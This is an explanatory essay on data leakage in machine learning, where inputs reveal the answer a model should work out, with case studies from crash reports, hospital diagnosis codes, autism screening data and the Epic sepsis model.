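# Inputs That Reveal the Answer a Model Is Meant to Work Out

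## What it means for an input to contain the answer

In machine learning, leakage is the presence of information about the correct answer where a model should not find it. It can enter through the training data or through how researchers split their data for testing. It can also be in the input, as when a model has to diagnose a patient, classify a document or predict an outcome, and part of the text or table it receives already reveals the answer. The model can then score well without the reasoning the task is meant to test, and its score does not show how well it would do without that information.

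Police crash reports can contain the answer a model is meant to work out. Chhetri, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction*, had models sort Texas crashes into three grades (no injury, minor or moderate injury, severe or fatal injury) using coded fields and the investigating officer's narrative. The narrative comes from the completed report, so it can cover the aftermath as well as the crash. In an invented example, a sedan runs a stop sign, a pickup hits it on the driver's side, and the two people in the sedan "were transported" to a "university hospital" "for possible injuries". Those three phrases are among the ones Chhetri and colleagues identified in real narratives as revealing the severity.

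A model can grade this crash without considering speed, angle of impact, seat belts or the driver's age. The word "transported" alone makes the no-injury grade unlikely, and "possible injuries" is close to the official wording of the middle grade. A model that had learned only to look for mention of an ambulance would grade this record correctly, but it would give the same grade to a very different collision whose record ended with the same sentence.

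The answer is the output that the task requires and the scorer checks, here the severity grade. The evidence is the part of the input from which the model is meant to work out the answer, here the road, the vehicles, the people and what happened to them in the collision. A leaking field is a part of the input, such as a phrase, code, label or log entry, that reveals the answer because someone produced it from the answer or from a judgement of the answer. Decision time is when the system must give its output in real use. A dispatcher choosing how many ambulances to send must decide minutes after the crash, before the sentence about the hospital exists. A clerk who codes finished reports a month later has that same sentence on the page, and it would be odd to ignore it.

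### Why correlation cannot define a leak

Leaking fields predict the answer very well, but so does good evidence, so a strong correlation with the answer is not enough to define a leak. Being thrown from the vehicle, for example, presumably goes with severe injury, and nobody would call that a leak. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) write in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* that exploiting relationships between inputs and outcome is a goal of learning, but that leakage can still make the resulting prediction meaningless.

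A small experiment by Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, illustrates the limits of using performance scores to identify a leak. They predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, first with mechanical ventilation among the inputs and then without it. The AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Precision, the share of flagged patients who did enter intensive care, fell from 0.49 to 0.17. But removing a strong, legitimate predictor could produce an equally large drop. Ventilation is a leak because it usually starts after the patient has reached intensive care. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues conclude that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that an analyst needs to understand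 the order in which the inputs and the outcome occur. That seems right about defining a leak but too pessimistic about finding one, since an analyst can at least use a suspicious score to decide where to look.

Their criterion, that a leaking variable is a consequence of the outcome, works for predicting future events but needs revising for diagnosis, where nearly all the evidence is a consequence of the answer. Pneumonia causes a cough, for example, and a model that relies on the cough is still doing the task. A prescription is different because it comes from a doctor who has already concluded that the disease is there, so a model that relies on it is copying the doctor. Whether a field contains the answer therefore depends on both when it was created and what it came from.

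### The decision-time rule

The rule goes back to data mining. Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the answer) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Leaks had caused controversy in public data-mining competitions in 2010 and 2011, and they complained that earlier work had left the idea largely unexplored. The word "legitimately" makes the definition depend on what the model is for, which can't be determined from the data values alone. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, makes the time explicit by defining a leak as information about the target that would not legitimately be available when the model makes its prediction.

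Claudia Perlich, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, gave an example in *Predictive Models on Random Data*, an interview on the Data Skeptic podcast. Researchers at Amazon wanted to find customers who might buy jewelry, and used spending in every other category as the input. The model ranked people who had bought nothing else as the best prospects. A person enters the customer database only by buying something, so a customer with no spending elsewhere must have bought jewelry. Testing on held-back customers could not have exposed the mistake, because they came from the same flawed database. Perlich's remedy was to keep the purchase dates and use everything a person has bought up to now to predict how likely they are to buy jewelry in the next month.

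*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) expresses the same idea as a formula, for models that warn of students likely to fail an online course. Every record r in the course log has a timestamp τ(r), and a warning at time t may use only the records in {r : τ(r) ≤ t}. If a warning is due on day 14 of a 56-day course, the modeler must remove all records from day 15 onward before computing any totals, because a click count summed over the whole course includes the later weeks even if it is labeled day 14. The paper's procedure also records the latest timestamp behind each group of inputs and stops the run if that timestamp is later than t.

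A timestamp does not always show when information became available. If a student hands in an essay on day 13 and the teacher marks it on day 20, the submission falls before a day-14 cutoff, but nobody could have seen the score on day 14. The public dataset that Lê and colleagues used does not record when grades were released, so they state that they had to assume each score became visible on submission.

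A harder case is a field that exists well before decision time but comes from somebody's judgement of the answer. Its timing makes it fair to use, but it still reveals the answer because of where it came from. Much of the disagreement about leaking inputs concerns such fields.

### Five kinds of leak

The most direct way for an input to contain the answer is to state it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) concerns models that read the description of a legal case and predict which statutes apply. In a spot check of two datasets, some descriptions already named the statute.

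An input can also contain the answer by recording what happened afterwards. For example, a record of ventilation can reveal that a patient was admitted to intensive care. Hospital diagnosis codes can also reveal later events because they become final only after discharge, as Ramadan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. Another study predicted new cases of high blood pressure within the next year with an AUROC of 0.870, but five of its six most important variables were common blood-pressure drugs. In response, Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues suspected that the model could be picking out people who already had the condition but had no diagnosis on file.

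An input can also reveal the answer by recording a person's earlier judgement. Doctors write their first hypotheses into a patient's notes, and a model that predicts the final diagnosis from those notes may, as Ghassemi and colleagues observe, confirm only that doctors are consistent. Treatment can reveal a judgement too. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, give the example of antibiotics started for sepsis, which show that someone already thinks the patient has it. Ghassemi and colleagues give another example: "if the ventilator is turned off in the preceding hour, predict death". The ventilator is turned off before the death, so this input would pass a check on timestamps. Turning it off commonly follows a decision by the patient and the family to withdraw care, and a prediction based on it has no clinical use.

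Some inputs contain the answer because the label was calculated from them. In a public dataset for autism screening in toddlers, each record has the answers to ten questions, a total score and a label for autism traits. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, confirmed that the label is assigned exactly when the score is above 3. Earlier studies of this dataset and a similar one for older people gave models the questionnaire answers and reported accuracy above 95%. A model that reaches this accuracy has relearned how to add up the answers and apply a cutoff. When Ben Ammar and Karamti removed the questionnaire and left only background facts such as age, sex and family history, a standard method reached an AUROC of 0.766 on the two datasets combined.

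The autism data differs from the other kinds because no input arrives late and the answer is derived from the input field, not the reverse. The case still belongs with them because the model can reach the label without learning anything about autism, so the effect on the score is the same. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) uses the term "feature-to-target leakage" for both this case and inputs that are present during training but missing in real use.

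Hindsight text, a description that someone wrote after learning the answer, is the hardest kind to pinpoint because the choice of details points to the answer even where the text never names it. For example, an officer who knows that a driver died may well measure skid marks that would go unrecorded after a minor bump. Chhetri and colleagues warn about such indirect patterns and do not assume that their cleaned narratives are free of them.

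Fact-checking has the same problem, since web pages published after a claim has circulated may already reflect the verdict on it. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes an attempt to keep only the evidence from before each claim. This left no evidence for 54% of the claims with a two-way verdict in AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web. The filter also dropped the many pages with no reliable date, so part of the inflation the paper measures comes from missing evidence rather than hindsight.

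### Answers that a model remembers

All five kinds are found in the input. A model can also get an answer from its training, which is a separate problem with separate remedies. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking a language model whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the model's training data runs past that date, the model may recall what happened. This can happen even if the question contains no hint and never appeared in the training data, because later news reports are enough. Overlap is a cruder version, in which test records appear in the training set. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, review a taxonomy that separates overlap from "label leakage", its term for input features that map directly onto the correct labels.

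Masking, which means hiding a leaking field or phrase from the model, does nothing about an answer that the model remembers from training. Conversely, a model whose training ended years before a crash can still use the phrase "university hospital" in the narrative. Both problems can affect the same test. Most of the claims in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* predate the training cutoff of the language model that judges them, so removing the later web pages does not affect what the model remembers.

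### How a leak inflates a score

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but breaks down under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Shortcut learning occurs when training settles on such a rule, and an input field that leaks the answer makes one readily available.

A model can find a shortcut even in a field that does not leak the answer. Perlich recalled a contest to detect breast cancer from medical images in which adding the patient's ID number improved the model by about 30 percent. The numbers were not derived from diagnoses, but they came in blocks from different sites, including a screening center with little cancer and a treatment center with a lot.

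Ability, from here on, means how well a model does on the task from the evidence alone. Its route is the set of input parts that actually determine its output in a given case. An accuracy figure blends the results of different routes, and simple arithmetic shows how much that can matter. If a share s of the test records contains a leaking field, then

measured accuracy = s × (accuracy on leaking records) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on the rest).

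Suppose 40% of the records leak the answer (s = 0.4), and the model gets 98% of those right and 60% of the others. Its measured accuracy is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.392 + 0.360 = 0.752, though its ability, measured on the records that don't leak, is 0.60. Sharma calls the gap between the leaked score and the clean one evaluation inflation, and here it is about 15 points.

Leaks also distort comparisons between models. A second model that doesn't use the leaking fields and is right 70% of the time on both leaking and non-leaking records is better at the task, but it would score 0.70, below the first model's 0.752. Progress is harder to see as well. If the first model's ability rose from 0.60 to 0.70, its measured accuracy would rise by only six points, because its accuracy on the leaking records would barely change.

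The share s can be small. *Note2Narr* (2026) reports an audit of narratives that an AI system wrote from counselors' notes on students. The student's true condition and its severity appeared together for 14 of 224 students (6.25%), and looser diagnostic phrasing appeared for 47 (about 21%). With the invented accuracies from the example above, those shares would inflate measured accuracy by about 2.4 and 8 points.

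The example also assumes that the model's ability is 0.60 on every record, but leaking records could be easier to begin with. If the model would have got 80% of them right from the evidence alone, its overall ability is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.68, and the inflation shrinks to about 7 points. The 0.60 could also overstate what the model can do from the crash alone. Where officers routinely note hospital transport, a narrative without such a note suggests that nobody was badly hurt, so the leak can help the model even on records that seem to have none.

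## The case for removing every field that reveals the answer

The strictest way to deal with fields that reveal the answer is to remove all of them before training or testing a model. If a model's score depends on information that will be missing in real use, the score doesn't show how well the model will do there. A field that restates the outcome doesn't help even when it is available, because anyone who can see the prediction could have looked at the field instead.

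In an example from *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, radiologists label medical images as healthy or diseased to create training data, and the model learns from the notes they make. The finished system is meant to spare them this work, so the notes won't be available when it runs. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, doesn't reveal the problem, because the test images come with notes too. Lasko and colleagues compare such leaks to accidental unblinding in a clinical trial, where someone who shouldn't know which patients received the treatment finds out.

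*A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with a leak, built by a team at Duke University to warn of sepsis in children up to six hours ahead. It reached an AUROC of 0.936 on held-back patients and 0.937 on patients from a later period. The team then ran it on live patients for two months in the hospital's record system, without showing its alarms to bedside staff. They expected about two alarms a day and got about 30, including one for almost every patient in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

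The cause was the length of the records. The team had cut each septic child's record at the onset of sepsis but left the other records whole, so the septic ones averaged 39.6 hours and the others 77.3. Padding and a normalization step made this difference easy for the model to detect, and it learned to associate short records with sepsis, even though every new arrival has a short record. When the team retrained the model without the normalization step, its AUROC on past patients was 0.782. No single field contained the answer, but the failure fits the availability argument, since nobody at the bedside knows how long a record will end up being.

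Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that the model that relied on blood-pressure drugs is redundant, because a doctor who sees one of these drugs in the record can infer high blood pressure without it. They grant that the model could do well in a prediction contest, where only the score counts, but see little clinical interest in it. They also think it harms science, because its high AUROC gives a false idea of how predictable new cases are.

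### Billing codes and deaths in hospital

The most detailed evidence for the strict view comes from Ramadan and colleagues, who studied the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. In their hypothetical example, a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, is later diagnosed with appendicitis, goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, the only available diagnosis is abdominal pain. The finished record has codes for everything that followed, so a model that receives the full list can "predict" the death from the septic shock and cardiac arrest that led up to it.

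To see how well a model could perform with the codes alone, Ramadan and colleagues left out vital signs, laboratory results and medications. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients between 2008 and 2019, and 2.0% of the admissions ended in death. They trained on the earlier admissions and tested on the latest fifth, excluding from the test any patients who appeared in the training data.

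Three standard methods reached AUROCs of 0.976, 0.971 and 0.973, higher than those of published models that used the same database and many more kinds of input. The simplest method, a logistic regression, gives each code an odds ratio, the factor by which the code multiplies the odds of death when the other codes stay the same. The odds ratio was about 220 for cardiac arrest, 113 for brain death and 98 for an encounter for palliative care. Some of these figures are very uncertain (the 95% interval for brain death runs from 13 to 948), but a brain death code reveals the outcome whatever its exact odds ratio. In the other two models, a do-not-resuscitate order was one of the two most important codes.

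More strangely, a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may indicate that nothing worse was going on. If so, even a code with no medical connection to death can reflect knowledge of the outcome, and deleting only the obvious codes would not be enough.

The experiment does not show how much of the 0.97 comes from hindsight. Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on only the diagnoses doctors knew at admission, and some of the strongest codes, such as a relapse of acute myeloid leukemia, could well have been known by then. The result does show that the finished list of codes is nearly enough on its own to predict who died.

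They also checked how common this mistake is. In November 2024 they searched for prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III, and worked down from the most cited per year until they had 50 for each database. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that stay as inputs. The documentation of both databases warns against this.

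The review covers only these two databases. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, which usually has poorer documentation, but acknowledge that they have no findings to support this. The 40.2% is also only the share of studies that used the codes, and doesn't measure how far each study's score would fall without them. In a model with hundreds of other inputs, the drop might be small.

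Some researchers already follow the strict rule. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) concerns a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a stay. The researchers left out MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes because they have no timestamps, so nobody could verify that they were available at 48 hours. They also found that an earlier version of the model had received the total length of the stay, which is unknown until discharge. Longer stays were associated with death, so they removed this field and replaced all their previously reported results.

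### When the use decides what counts as a leak

Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that the usual advice, the "no time machine rule", is too simple for clinical models. They ask modelers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions before deciding whether an input is a problem.

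Cadence is when and how often the model makes a prediction. It mattered for the Duke model, whose trial involved two of the framework's authors. In testing, the developers gave the model all the data for a stay at once, but the live model ran every 15 minutes on whatever had arrived so far. Because of this difference, even a test on later patients missed the leak.

Perspective and applicability seem to concern whether the model is meant to look ahead or back in time, and which patients it is for. A hospital can use discharge codes to count last year's sepsis cases because those stays are over, but the codes are no use to a bedside alarm, which has to work before discharge. A test of a model for finding new cases of high blood pressure should not include people who already take drugs for the condition.

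Davis and colleagues therefore distinguish appropriate from inappropriate leakage and describe the choice as a tradeoff in a model's design. Their position is weaker than calling for the removal of every leaking field. They keep the argument from availability but tie it to a stated use.

### Labels calculated from the inputs

When researchers calculate the label from the inputs, as with the autism label and its questionnaire score, everything the model needs is available from the start, so unavailability is not a reason to remove those inputs. Ben Ammar and Karamti removed the inputs used to calculate the autism label in stages and measured the AUROC each time. In the table, "background" means age, age group, sex, jaundice at birth and family history of autism.

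| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Background, ten answers and total score | 1.000 |
| Background and ten answers | 0.946 |
| Background only | 0.766 |
| Background without age group | 0.694 |
| Background without age or age group | 0.536 |
| Background only, toddlers alone | 0.615 |
| Background only, older group alone | 0.733 |

The second figure probably falls short of 1 because the label for the older group does not follow the cutoff exactly. Of the 2,880 people in that group who scored 6 or more, 1,076 have a negative label. The lower rows show that even 0.766 is too high. Removing the leak exposed a different shortcut, in which a model can gain a lot by recognizing which dataset a record came from, since about 69% of the toddlers have a positive label, against about 30% of the older group.

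Deleting the questionnaire answers did not produce a useful model either. In its original validation, the toddler questionnaire identified about 91% of the children with autism and correctly ruled it out in about 89% of those without, so it would make no sense to replace its ten questions with a child's age and sex. Ben Ammar and Karamti recommend using clinicians' diagnoses as the label instead, which would make the questionnaire answers legitimate evidence. They cite earlier work in which small sets of these answers predicted such diagnoses. When a label is calculated from the inputs, changing the label seems better than deleting the inputs, which leaves the model predicting the same artificial label from worse information.

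Chronic kidney disease raises the same issue, because doctors define it partly by laboratory measurements such as blood creatinine and urine albumin. In *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026) reviewed 19 studies and scored each for leakage. The 14 studies with high leakage scores reported a mean accuracy of 95.48%, compared with 80.16% for the five with low scores. Hossain and colleagues treat this gap of about 15 points as evidence that leakage inflates accuracy.

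Much of that gap probably has a cause other than leakage. The studies used different patients, and all eight that relied on one popular dataset of 400 people are in the high-leakage group. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues trained four models with and without the defining measurements. Including them raised accuracy from 92.5%–97.5% to 98.75%–100%. The gain was 1.25 to 7.5 points depending on the model, much less than the gap between studies. Every accuracy in the test is a multiple of 1.25%, which suggests that there were only 80 test patients and the smallest gain came from a single person.

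Their scoring also penalizes some inputs that look legitimate. One study received a high leakage score for using creatinine, even though it measured creatinine before the outcome. A high level today largely defines kidney disease today, but it is ordinary evidence about who will have the disease in five years. Another review, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, accepts that a model using the defining measurements can be useful for classifying patients automatically, but not that its accuracy is evidence of early prediction. The redundancy argument should be limited in the same way, because applying a known rule to thousands of records can save work, as long as nobody presents the results as early predictions.

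A third audit from 2026 examines a related kind of field, one that probably exists because of the diagnosis. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) used a US health survey of 442,067 people to predict who reported ever having had a heart attack. With all 39 inputs, ten models had AUROCs between 0.8905 and 0.8933. Removing two inputs, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440. Removing a history of stroke lowered it by about another 0.008. A version with only the 15 items that people could report without any contact with a doctor still reached about 0.82.

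The loss was nearly the same for every model, from logistic regression to large pretrained systems, so it must come from the fields and not the choice of method. Bin Tareaf and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a model that uses angina in this way is "transcribing a record back to itself". Angina is a real warning sign, and a one-time survey of people's medical history does not establish whether it was diagnosed before or after the heart attack. Some of the lost 0.05 may therefore be information loss, the fall in accuracy that occurs when removing a leak also removes legitimate evidence.

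Most of the AUROC remained after the removal, but the area under the precision–recall curve fell more, from about 0.42 to 0.26. This measure gives more weight to false alarms, since it reflects how many of the flagged people really are cases. Only 5.7% of the respondents reported a heart attack, so for a screening program this drop probably matters more than the drop in AUROC.

### Diagnoses that doctors know on arrival

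The main objection to deleting hospital codes is that many diagnoses are already known at the start of a stay. A broken limb or a burn is obvious on arrival, and diabetes is often on file from earlier visits. Deleting the codes for these conditions removes evidence that any doctor would use. Ramadan and colleagues accept this, and write that chronic conditions carried over from previous visits "can safely be assumed as known".

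Supporters of removal reply that although the facts may be known early, the codes are not. In MIMIC, trained staff derive the codes from doctors' signed notes after discharge, and the database keeps only the final list. An analyst who finds a code for a broken hip on that list cannot tell whether the patient arrived with the fracture or fell on the ward. Many hospitals flag conditions that were present on admission, but coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes, so it is also a judgement made in hindsight.

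Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying on storage time, which is when the hospital's record system saved an entry. The way hospitals run these models supports this advice. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that a live system takes whatever the hospital's databases hold at that moment and repeats the steps that prepared the training data. If the training data included entries that staff saved days later, those entries will be missing when the live system runs. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, add that hours can pass between taking a sample, producing the result and making it visible to staff, so they reject using the final value in a database as a substitute for what staff could see earlier.

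Codes from earlier admissions are another option, as long as nobody has since edited them in a dispute with an insurer. A time-stamped problem list, the running list of a patient's conditions, would also work, but MIMIC does not include one. Ramadan and colleagues want every paper to state where each class of variable came from and when it became available.

With these substitutes, a model can still use the fact after the code is removed. If a patient with diabetes was in the same hospital two years ago, the code from that visit can stay in the input when the code from the current stay is removed. A patient on a first visit has no earlier codes, so the input may contain nothing about the diabetes even if the patient mentioned it on arrival. The reply therefore works only where the hospital has another dated source for the same information. It also narrows the rule to removing fields that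 nobody can show were available in time, which is a smaller group than all the fields that reveal the answer.

Even a code with a reliable date has limits, according to Ramadan and colleagues, because it reflects what clinicians thought and not the patient's actual condition. But a judgement that is already on the screen cannot be removed on grounds of availability. Yang and colleagues class discharge codes and later notes as leakage, but not the tests and consultations that doctors order because they suspect something is wrong. For example, a sepsis alert that follows an order for a blood test breaks no rule about timing. Anyone who wants to remove the order from the input has to argue from redundancy, by showing that the alert adds nothing to what the doctor already suspects.

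## The case for using whatever is known when the decision is made

The reply to the redundancy argument is that doctors already treat a colleague's suspicion of sepsis as evidence, so a system that can't use it works from less information than the staff it is meant to help. On this view, the decision-time rule is the only restriction a modeler needs.

Suspicion can also come before any measurable change in the patient. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed research on hospital wards in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* and reported that nurses often recognize deterioration through intuition rather than routine vital signs.

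Some simple mathematics supports this view. Let E be the evidence and F a leaking field that is present at decision time. Any rule that predicts from E alone is also a rule for predicting from E and F, because it can ignore F. Therefore

lowest possible error using E and F ≤ lowest possible error using E alone.

Hiding F can't improve the best available prediction and may make it worse. But this inequality concerns the best possible rule, which a trained model may not find, and it assumes that F keeps the meaning it had in the training data. It also measures error against the label, and a prediction can match the label very well without changing what anybody does.

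### Coding a report and predicting an outcome

When a task is to record what somebody wrote, the answer is supposed to be in the text. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) had a model answer up to 27 set questions about each of 195,857 Texas crash narratives. These narratives can mention details that the report form has no box for, such as a seizure or a lost wheel. To check the model, they asked human coders what the narrative stated, rather than what had probably happened. The model's F1 score against the coders' answers, which combines the share of true items it finds with the share of its findings that are right, was 0.908. If one of the questions is whether anyone went to hospital, masking the sentence about the hospital would make it impossible to answer.

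Injury coding works the same way. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, trained models to assign standard US injury codes to written reports of severe workplace accidents. On 15,439 test reports, the models chose the right code 84% of the time for the part of the body, 82% for the nature of the injury, 75% for the event and 69% for the source. A report that mentions a broken wrist reveals the answer, but the employer wrote the report to provide that information.

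The mistake to worry about in coding is an answer the text does not support. When Smetana and colleagues tried their models on 100 reports of deaths, the amputation model flagged 39 of them, although the author who labeled the reports found no amputations. The training reports included no deaths, so the model was probably applying patterns from reports of nonfatal accidents to reports of fatal ones.

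A prediction is supposed to give somebody information they don't already have. The hospital sentence is therefore a leak when the task is to predict how badly people will be hurt, though it is a proper input when the task is to answer a coding question. Many disputes about leaking fields would be shorter if researchers stated whether the system is meant to code or to predict.

### What an order reveals about sepsis

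Sepsis alerts are the most closely studied prediction task of this kind. In sepsis, the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals run models that score every patient's risk several times an hour.

A doctor who suspects sepsis typically orders a blood culture to check for bacteria and a lactate test, because a high lactate level can mean that tissues are short of oxygen. The doctor may also start antibiotics before the results come back. Each order enters the record at once. A model that takes orders as inputs can therefore raise a patient's score as soon as the doctor acts, even if the patient's temperature and blood pressure haven't changed, and the alert then goes to the doctor who placed the order.

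A model can score well using culture orders alone. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that doctors order cultures for 100 patients, including 40 of the 50. A model that gives a high score to patients with a culture order and a low score to everyone else correctly identifies 80% of the patients with sepsis and about 94% of those without it (890 of 950). With only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of those two shares, about 0.87. If the test counts only scores from before the orders, all 1,000 patients have the same low score and the AUROC is 0.5.

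However, 60 of the 100 patients with a culture order in the example do not have sepsis. A model that used vital signs to tell them apart from the other 40 would still help the doctor. A test that stops at the first order would not measure this benefit.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells medical records software that covers 54% of patients in the United States, by its chief executive's count. In 2018 it released a sepsis model whose inputs included antibiotics. Early evaluations of the model's performance differed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites one that reported an AUROC of 0.63 and another that reported 0.83 and used diagnosis codes to decide who had sepsis.

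Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how well the model performed before doctors acted. They used the scores it had already produced during 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before that point. When Kamran and colleagues dropped every score after the first such order, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Of the patients the model flagged before any such order, 5% went on to have sepsis, about the same share as among all patients.

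They also tried each order separately, and the AUROC was 0.61 before an order for fluids but 0.53 before an order for a blood culture, which doctors may place only when their suspicion is strong. Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

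That explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, and no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15, and more than half of that loss could come from the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier, with less data on file. The 0.47 result is good evidence that Epic's model gave no useful warning before doctors acted at this hospital, but weaker evidence that copying orders was the main reason.

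*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, found the same problem with timing. The median warning time was 0 minutes, and the alert caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window.

In response to the Michigan study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*) that other organizations, with different workflows, had published on the model's positive effect on patient outcomes. This is the right kind of evidence, but there isn't much of it. Dutta and colleagues know of one study with a possible improvement, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alert was introduced. But it was a before-and-after comparison that identified sepsis from billing codes, so staff who had become more aware of sepsis may simply have recorded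 more mild cases.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it prospectively on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. They calculated the AUROC up to the onset of sepsis, and again up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The warning times in the table are for patients the model correctly flagged, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

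| Health system | AUROC before onset | AUROC before first order | Median warning before first order | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 20% |

Stopping at the first order lowers the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so this version does far more than detect orders. It also beat the first version, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients before onset. But a high AUROC did not mean a long warning. Michigan had the lowest AUROC and the longest warning, while in Oregon at least a quarter of the correct alerts came with essentially no warning.

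Easy comparisons probably account for some of the high figures. The median visit at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours, and it is easy to rank someone who soon goes home from the emergency department below someone with sepsis. The alerts were also live, so clinicians may have placed some of the orders in response to them. That would be a real benefit, but it could also inflate the measured accuracy, because the study's definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, requires both a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version came in.

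The definition also makes it harder to measure what an alert adds. A patient whom nobody ever suspected of having sepsis, and who never received a culture and antibiotics, counts as not having it. An alert for that patient counts as a false alarm, even though it might be the most valuable kind.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version without showing its scores to staff during 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in and around Boston. Its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under a federal surveillance definition. When they used only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics were ordered, the AUROC fell slightly under the Medicare definition and did not fall under the other two. When they used only scores from before the first lactate order, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under Sepsis-3.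 They nevertheless conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis.

The results for cultures and antibiotics are less reassuring than they seem. In this study, the onset of sepsis under Sepsis-3 is the time of the culture or the antibiotics, whichever came first. The main analysis had therefore already left out nearly everything after those orders, so a second cut at the same point could hardly change the score. The small drop appeared under the Medicare definition, which sets the onset by signs of inflammation and organ failure.

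The lactate result is harder to interpret because the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38 while the AUROC fell. That would be strange if the model had only lost information. More likely, the cut also changed which patients were in the test, leaving a sicker group with more sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 without any cut. The AUROC may therefore have dropped because the remaining patients were harder to tell apart, rather than because the model relied on the lactate order, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

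How researchers count the scores affects the results even more than where they stop. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals. They first gave each stay a single score, as most studies do. They used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, but picking out those eight hours requires knowing when the sepsis will begin, which nobody on the ward knows. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got higher AUROCs,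 between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window, so the size of the drop depends on the hospital and the method.

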